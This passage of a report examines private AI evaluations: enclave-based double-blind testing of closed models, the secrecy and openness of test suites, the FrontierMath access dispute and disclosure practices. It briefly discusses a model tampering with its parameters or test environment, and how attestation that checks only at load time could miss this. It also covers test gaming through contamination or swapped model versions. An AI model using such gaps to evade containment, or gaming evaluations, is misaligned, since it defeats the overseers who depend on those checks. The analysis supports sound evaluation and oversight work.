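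Encryption keeps the data from the operator, but the program inside the enclave still has to read it. A dishonest program could simply send the data out. The parties therefore need to know exactly which software is running, and they find out through a process called remote attestation:

1. As each piece of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
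2. The processor signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts. It also sends a random number that must appear in the signed record, so nobody can reuse an old one.
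4. If everything matches, the party sends its data in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.

A fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, so anyone can rebuild the software and get the same fingerprint.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running this program and then sends in their balance.

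According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to break the protection of a well-built enclave. A badly built one is easier to defeat. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses enclaves to run AI on private messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of high severity, which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

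### The double-blind procedure

An AI test is harder to arrange than the millionaires' comparison because both sides may want to hide code as well as data. The company's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and the tester's scoring code can reveal what counts as a good answer. An enclave does not hide code automatically. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that the processor must start with an unencrypted program, which can then fetch encrypted code.

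But neither side wants to approve code it can't read. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only operations on an agreed list. Hidden code may multiply matrices, for example, but may not open a network connection. The tester can then be confident that the company's code cannot send the tasks out, even without knowing what it calculates. The full procedure uses PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

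1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the tasks and the scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both sides request the signed record of the enclave's software and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the tasks to develop against.
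5. Each side uploads its real data and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with a signed confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted operations.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both sides, as they chose when they submitted the code.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

| | 2024 | 2026, AVERI | 2026, Singapore |
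|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) |
| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unused AILuminate prompts | Singapore AISI's private prompts |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google | Google |
| Published results | Timings | No scores | No scores |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first trial, which OpenMined ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential tasks. With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Transferring the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The researcher could see the model's architecture,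 which a company would normally want to hide. Neither side had a real secret at stake, so the trial could not show whether either would trust an enclave with one.

In 2026 both sides had secrets to protect. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, but Google does not publish its parameters. The first tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a research organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. It used AILuminate, a suite that checks whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs AILuminate, describes a set of 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, with reserves to replace old ones. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's responses, and its staff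 graded the responses.

Singapore's institute then tested the same model with prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see either tester's prompts or the responses, and neither tester could see the model's parameters.

The trials showed that organisations would place real secrets in an enclave and that the test would run, but they produced no public evidence about Gemini's safety. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score. Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts or report any attempt to break the protection. Running some public prompts both in the enclave and through Google's ordinary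 service would have been a useful extra check, because similar results would have suggested that the enclave held the same model that customers use.

### Google's part in the protection

Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, acknowledge several weaknesses, including that the team could not rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source components. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only permitted operations. This matters because that code handled the prompts in readable form. The program that served the model used a connection that works only within one machine, which left fewer ways to send data out. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

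Google also publishes the expected fingerprints for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce them because Google uses private keys to build the software. Google's own services signed and verified the record of what was running. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider can't cheat without the chip maker's help. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the prompts, and it supplied some of the evidence that it couldn't see them.

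The 2024 trial was better designed in this respect. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA verified the enclave, so neither Anthropic nor AISI had to rely on the other's word. To do the same, Google would have to put Gemini's parameters on another company's servers. Even so, the 2026 arrangement protects a tester better than sending prompts through a company's interface, where the company receives them in plain text and can simply save them. Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read the prompts.

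### Larger models

The Gemini test ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 such processors. These would have to exchange data over encrypted connections, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of the exchanges could reveal information about the model.

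Some evidence suggests that larger models can run in enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The enclave slowed the model by about 7% in normal use and by 33% when the testers used tools that record its internal workings. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclave software. Because the model was public, the trial tested speed and feasibility but not a company's willingness to take part. The often-quoted slowdown of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA's measurements, not from the Gemini test.

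Computing time is a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck. A government institute that has only a few days with a model before release would need to settle both in advance.

### Agents in an enclave

Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly important for cybersecurity and government bodies. Many tests in these areas involve agents, which are much harder to put in an enclave. In the Gemini test, the model received a prompt and returned a response, whereas an agent on The Last Ones sends commands to a simulated network, reads the results and continues for up to 100 million tokens.

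AISI could put the whole network inside the protected system, but then both sides would have to review far more software. Or it could keep the network on its own machines and connect the enclave to it. That would keep the tasks safe, but the company would then worry that someone might use the connection to steal the model's parameters. A limit on traffic would help. At roughly four bytes per token, a run of 100 million tokens comes to 400 megabytes, or 0.04% of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Even if every byte carried stolen data, a thief would need 2,500 runs to copy the model.

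Internet access would be harder to allow, because an agent's searches could reveal the task to outsiders. The tester could supply local copies of software packages and documentation instead. The tester would also have to watch for dangerous behaviour without the company's help, since the company could no longer see what its model was doing.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain such models. If a model tampered with its parameters or its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the system would stop. But the attestation they describe takes fingerprints as software loads, and they note elsewhere that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed record. The system would have to keep checking during the run to catch a model that made such changes.

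### Private assurance and public scrutiny

An enclave mainly improves trust between the two parties. It could also help the public if the parties published the signed record with the score and fingerprints of the model and the tasks. Readers could then confirm that two tests used the same tasks without seeing them. They could also check whether the company had released the version it submitted, if it published a verifiable fingerprint of the released model. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk that a company submits one version and releases another to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and changed how their engines ran. But a fingerprint can't show whether the tasks are any good, and double-blind testing removes one of the few outside parties that might notice a faulty question.

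Some critics would prefer more openness. Bucknall and colleagues find the argument that the public should be able to examine how testers work compelling, but they propose accrediting testers instead, or publishing more about tests in less sensitive fields. They also discuss the view that companies can improve a test if they know how it works. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give testers more information about the model without seeing the test, and that greater independence may be worth some duplicated effort.

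Companies take part in most outside tests voluntarily, so testers have little power to insist on an enclave or on publishing a score. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. But these audits will check whether companies comply with the law, and the requirement does not cover government institutes' tests of what models can do.

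## What outsiders can check in each case

Nobody outside the institutes can rerun any of the private tests described so far. But the cases differ in how many people could notice a mistake and how much the tester published with the score.

In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. The models generally got about half right, and the best got about two-thirds. Scale says it holds the data out.

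| Case | Who has the tasks | Who has the result for each task | What the tester published | What outsiders can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (CAISI) | CAISI; companies hosting closed models received the programs but not necessarily the hidden tests | CAISI | Scores, token budget, short description | Only the public suites in the same evaluation |
| Chemistry QA and Biology QA (UK AISI) | AISI, its experts and probably the makers of closed models | AISI | Scores relative to experts, topics | Nothing |
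| Zero Energy (UK AISI) | AISI, SpecterOps, the NCSC and probably OpenAI | AISI and probably OpenAI | Successes, times, costs, caveats | Nothing |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | Anyone for ExploitBench; AISI and its contractors for The Last Ones | The two institutes | Scores, with the American models unnamed | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench |
| Face recognition (NIST) | NIST | NIST | Error rates by developer, image set and group of people | Nothing |
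| AITE (NIST) | NIST and the suppliers of the data | NIST | Scores, margins of error, formulas | Nothing |
| Double-blind Gemini test (Singapore) | Singapore's institute | Singapore's institute | No score | Nothing |
| DualChem (Scale and CAISSI) | Scale, its experts and presumably CAISSI | Scale and presumably CAISSI | Overall accuracy, topics | Nothing |

The last column is nearly the same for every case, so it matters more who else could catch an error. When AISI tests a closed model, the developer probably sees the tasks and can object to an unfair one. In NIST's face tests, the developers never see the photographs, but they know their own software well and can question a surprising result. In Singapore's test, only the institute could have noticed a faulty prompt.

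Much of what is missing from the published results has little to do with protecting tasks. CAISI could give the number of PortBench tasks and the weights behind its ratings, and the two institutes could name the American models they compared with Kimi K3, without helping anyone train a model to pass. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, proposes openness as the default and includes the tested model's identity and settings in the minimum that testers should disclose. If a suite is too hazardous to publish, ISED wants the tester to explain how it created and validated the questions, and perhaps to provide synthetic examples.

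ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developers they test. This matters for DualChem because Meta, which trains its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

### The case for openness

Outsiders find mistakes that the makers of a test have missed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes scoring errors in τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. In a private suite, the same kind of mistake can remain until the staff notice it, and they have missed large ones, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

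The choice of tasks can also decide a result even if every task is sound. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. If the tester keeps only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. Testers can also cause a milder version of this bias unintentionally. Wohnig and colleagues object that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five particular models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer.

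Outsiders can make that criticism because they know how the makers chose the questions. But they don't know whether CAISI tried PortBench on particular models before choosing its tasks. Even the direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess. If CAISI discarded tasks that American models solved, for example, the suite would be biased against those models.

Wohnig and colleagues argue that a private test gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. This objection is stronger when the curator works for a government. CAISI's critics suspect it of favouring American companies, but other motives are possible. An institute may prefer alarming results if it has to justify its budget, or reassuring ones if its government is trying to attract AI investment. Readers who can't inspect the tasks have to decide whether to trust the institute, because they can't assess its evidence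 themselves.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. Anyone can rerun a standard image recognition test, but little depends on the result. A company may release a model because testers found that it gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, yet outsiders usually see only a summary of that finding.

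### The case for secrecy

A tester can publish a private suite at any time but can't make it private again. ISED points out that public text is hard to keep out of training data, and a canary string only helps to detect the leak afterwards. Publishing part of a suite is also risky, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions reduces the risk substantially.

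Rerunning a public test also doesn't show whether the score reflects the model's ability. If the model trained on the questions, everyone who repeats the test will get the same inflated result. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar recommendation. It calls for public and philanthropic funders to support held-out test suites, kept under strict access controls by bodies outside the leading AI companies.

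Some tasks are also too hazardous to publish, and so is a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, because others could follow it to do the same. The two sides nearly agree on this, since Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want much more openness, don't ask anyone to publish such material.

### The facts in dispute

The disagreement over harmless suites is largely about facts that nobody has measured well, such as how much publication inflates scores. The leading models' steady scores on GSM1k support publishing the suites, while Olmo 3's large gain from training on MuSR questions supports keeping them private.

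The speed of a leak matters as well as its size, because models outgrow even secret suites. At the pace AISI measured, models may outgrow a new cyber suite in about 14 months. If publishing the suite took a year to affect new models, secrecy would add only about two months to its useful life, compared with about 11 months if it took three.

Nobody knows how many faults outsiders would find in private suites either. An institute could estimate this by giving a retired, harmless suite to outside researchers and comparing their list of faults with its own. Suppose the staff had found 10 faults and the outsiders found 8, with 4 on both lists. The staff would have found half of the 8 faults the outsiders found, which suggests they had found about half of all the faults, so the total would be around 20 (10 × 8 / 4). The estimate assumes the two groups search independently. If both tend to notice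 the same obvious faults, the true total is higher.

### FrontierMath and undisclosed access

Outsiders may not know who has seen a private suite. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems by dozens of mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project only after this announcement, in a note added to its paper.

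An anonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 main problems, owned them and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this before the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was providing funds but had not named OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

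There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company that can see the solutions can use them to compare versions of a model and keep the best, without training on them. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a better scaffold, more computing time or a different subset of the problems. Outsiders could not tell how much each of these mattered.

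Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It set aside about 50 of the main problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. When it added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, it kept 20 of them from OpenAI entirely.

Epoch AI can now compare a model's results on the problems OpenAI has seen with its results on the others, but on Tier 4 this comparison would detect only a large effect. If a model solves about half the problems, the difference between its scores on groups of 20 and 30 problems has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a 20-point difference could easily be luck.

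Government institutes could avoid this kind of dispute by publishing a list of everyone who has had access to each suite. No such list exists, so several entries in the table above are marked "probably".

### What testers disclose

Angulo and colleagues tried to measure how much testers reveal about their scores. They reviewed 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. Two outside coders took the first capability score in each document and looked for eight pieces of information about it. One was the elicitation budget, meaning how hard the tester tried to get the model's best performance. A full entry gives the scaffold and its version, the token or time limit, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them.

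The disclosure rates cover the 38 documents in the final sample, except the rate for acquired contamination, which covers the 21 in which a model could have obtained answers during the test. Kappa measures how much the coders agreed beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Information | Reported in full | At least mentioned | Coders agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
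| Scores for subgroups of tasks | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
| How to generate new tasks | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

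Agreement between coders was low, with a median kappa of 0.21, but some of the lowest values overstate the disagreement. If two coders each marked "absent" at random for 90% of documents, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and still have a kappa of zero. The actual coders mostly agreed that derivative and distributional contamination were absent.

Rarity does not explain the poor agreement on acquired contamination. Of the 18 disagreements left after the researchers clarified the instructions, 10 were about whether the question applied to the document. The coders also picked the same score to examine in only 25 of 35 documents.

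The finding that no document covers all five types of contamination is fairly reliable, because none fully addressed even the derivative type. The 13% figure for elicitation budgets is much less certain. Only five documents gave a full account of the budget, but 92% mentioned something about it, so the figure depends heavily on where the coders drew the line between a partial and a full account. Benchmark papers, rather than third-party reports, disclosed the most on seven of the eight items, and companies' system cards disclosed the least.

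### A proposal for three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a claim should carry less weight when fewer people can check it. They wrote their rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference:

- **Public.** The researchers release the prompts, code and scoring rules, or suitable substitutes, so that others can rerun the test. The claim gets full weight.
- **Controlled.** A confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the public gets a summary with reasons for what is missing. The result counts as strong but qualified evidence.
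- **Restricted.** Nobody outside can examine the material. The researchers may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The panel would have five to seven members, all unaffiliated academics or staff of national AI safety institutes. They would serve three-year terms and step aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years. One reviewer would be enough for material that is private but not hazardous. The trial would cover at most five papers a year.

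Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies would publish elsewhere. They reply that readers can learn something about a claim if the company refuses even confidential review. They concede that the panel could leak material or grow too close to the companies, since few people are qualified to serve.

The conference has no power over government reports, but governments could adopt the same rules. PortBench would then need only one reviewer and the cyber ranges a full panel. The panels would draw on institutes like AISI, which can't independently review their own work. Another country's institute could review it instead, though a review of CAISI by its British partner would probably not satisfy someone who distrusts both governments.

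### NIST AI 800-2

The US government's guidance for testers, *NIST AI 800-2*, has been a draft since 30 January 2026. It is voluntary and covers automated tests of language models and agents. It treats contamination as a risk to consider when choosing a suite. It also advises testers to share details and data and, as quoted by Princeton University, to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It calls the release of transcripts an emerging practice. A tester with a private suite could follow much of this advice without publishing the tasks, but releasing transcripts would normally reveal them.

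The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. They had used transcripts of τ-bench to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which they could not have learned from accuracy scores alone. They also wanted testers to repeat each task, as in their own study of 14 models, where they repeated each one five times. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks has the same average score as one that fails a different 30% each time, but the first is much easier to fix.

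In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked for publicly available tests of discrimination in fields such as housing and lending. They also asked NIST to address contamination in these tests. The letter does not discuss how the two requests might conflict. Its example of contamination is a model that does well because a test covers too few kinds of discrimination, which is a gap in the test rather than contamination.

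CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders can read only those that commenters posted themselves. No final version seems to have appeared, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft in July 2026. In November the agency opened comments on a different draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

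### Partial remedies

Publishing sample tasks is the easiest partial remedy. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its tasks, and Epoch AI released a few FrontierMath problems. Samples let outsiders judge the format and difficulty and check those particular answer keys, but they also show developers what to train on. A random sample is more informative than one picked by the tester, who may choose the best examples. If outsiders found no fault in 10 randomly chosen tasks, they could be 95% confident that no more than about a quarter of a large suite was faulty. With 30 tasks, the limit would fall to about 10%.

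A tester that **publishes a retired suite** lets outsiders check old scores in full, including how many of the tasks were faulty. The GSM1k team promised to do this, and Wohnig and colleagues list LiveBench, an academic suite with monthly updates, as public after each evaluation. Publishing a harmless suite has little downside unless the new suite reuses the same formats or sources, in which case the downside is large. The tester also has to stop using the old suite for good, which is a problem for AISI because it still uses old cyber tasks as anchors.

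Before a test, the tester could publish a **cryptographic hash**, or digital fingerprint, of each task and its answer. When a task is later revealed, outsiders could use its hash to check that the tester had not changed it after seeing the results. Wohnig and colleagues include this step in PeerBench, their prototype testing platform, and later reveal a random subset of tasks for others to check. If a tester had replaced 10 of 100 tasks, revealing 20 at random would expose at least one replacement about 90% of the time, provided that someone other than the tester chose the 20.

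The hashes reveal almost nothing if the tester first adds a long random string to each task. Without that string, someone could guess a short answer and check whether its hash matched. But a hash can't show that the tasks were fair or correct. None of the government testers in the table is known to have published hashes of its tasks. CAISI could also have published a hash of its list of suites and weights before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, to prove that it had chosen them in advance.

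**Accredited reviewers** can examine everything, including whether the tasks measure what the tester says they measure. The public still has to trust the reviewers, and each additional reader might leak the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues favour accreditation, and Anthropic lets outside reviewers read less redacted versions of its risk reports. In the nearest government example, the NCSC helped with the security review of Zero Energy, but the review missed the faulty router. The NCSC is also part of the same government as AISI. The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's credentials, because a reviewer who is looking for security problems may not notice a flaw in the measurement.

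Testers could also publish **item-level scores**, a table showing which models passed each numbered task, without publishing the tasks themselves. Outsiders could then recalculate CAISI's ratings with different weights, or leave out PortBench and check whether the eight-month lag remains. They could also look for tasks that weak models pass but the strongest models consistently fail, since the answer keys for those tasks may be wrong.

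If item-level scores were published, a company that had stored the questions and its own model's answers could learn which answers the tester had marked correct and build an answer key. Numbering the tasks in random order makes it harder to match scores to questions, but a company with results from several of its models could still match some of them. It would be safer to publish item-level scores only for open-weight models that the institute ran itself, or to wait until it retires the suite.

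In the government cases, outsiders get only coarser results, such as NIST's error rates by type of image and AISI's cyber results by level of difficulty. These breakdowns reveal much less about the tests than a score for every task would, but outsiders can't use them to identify individual faulty tasks.
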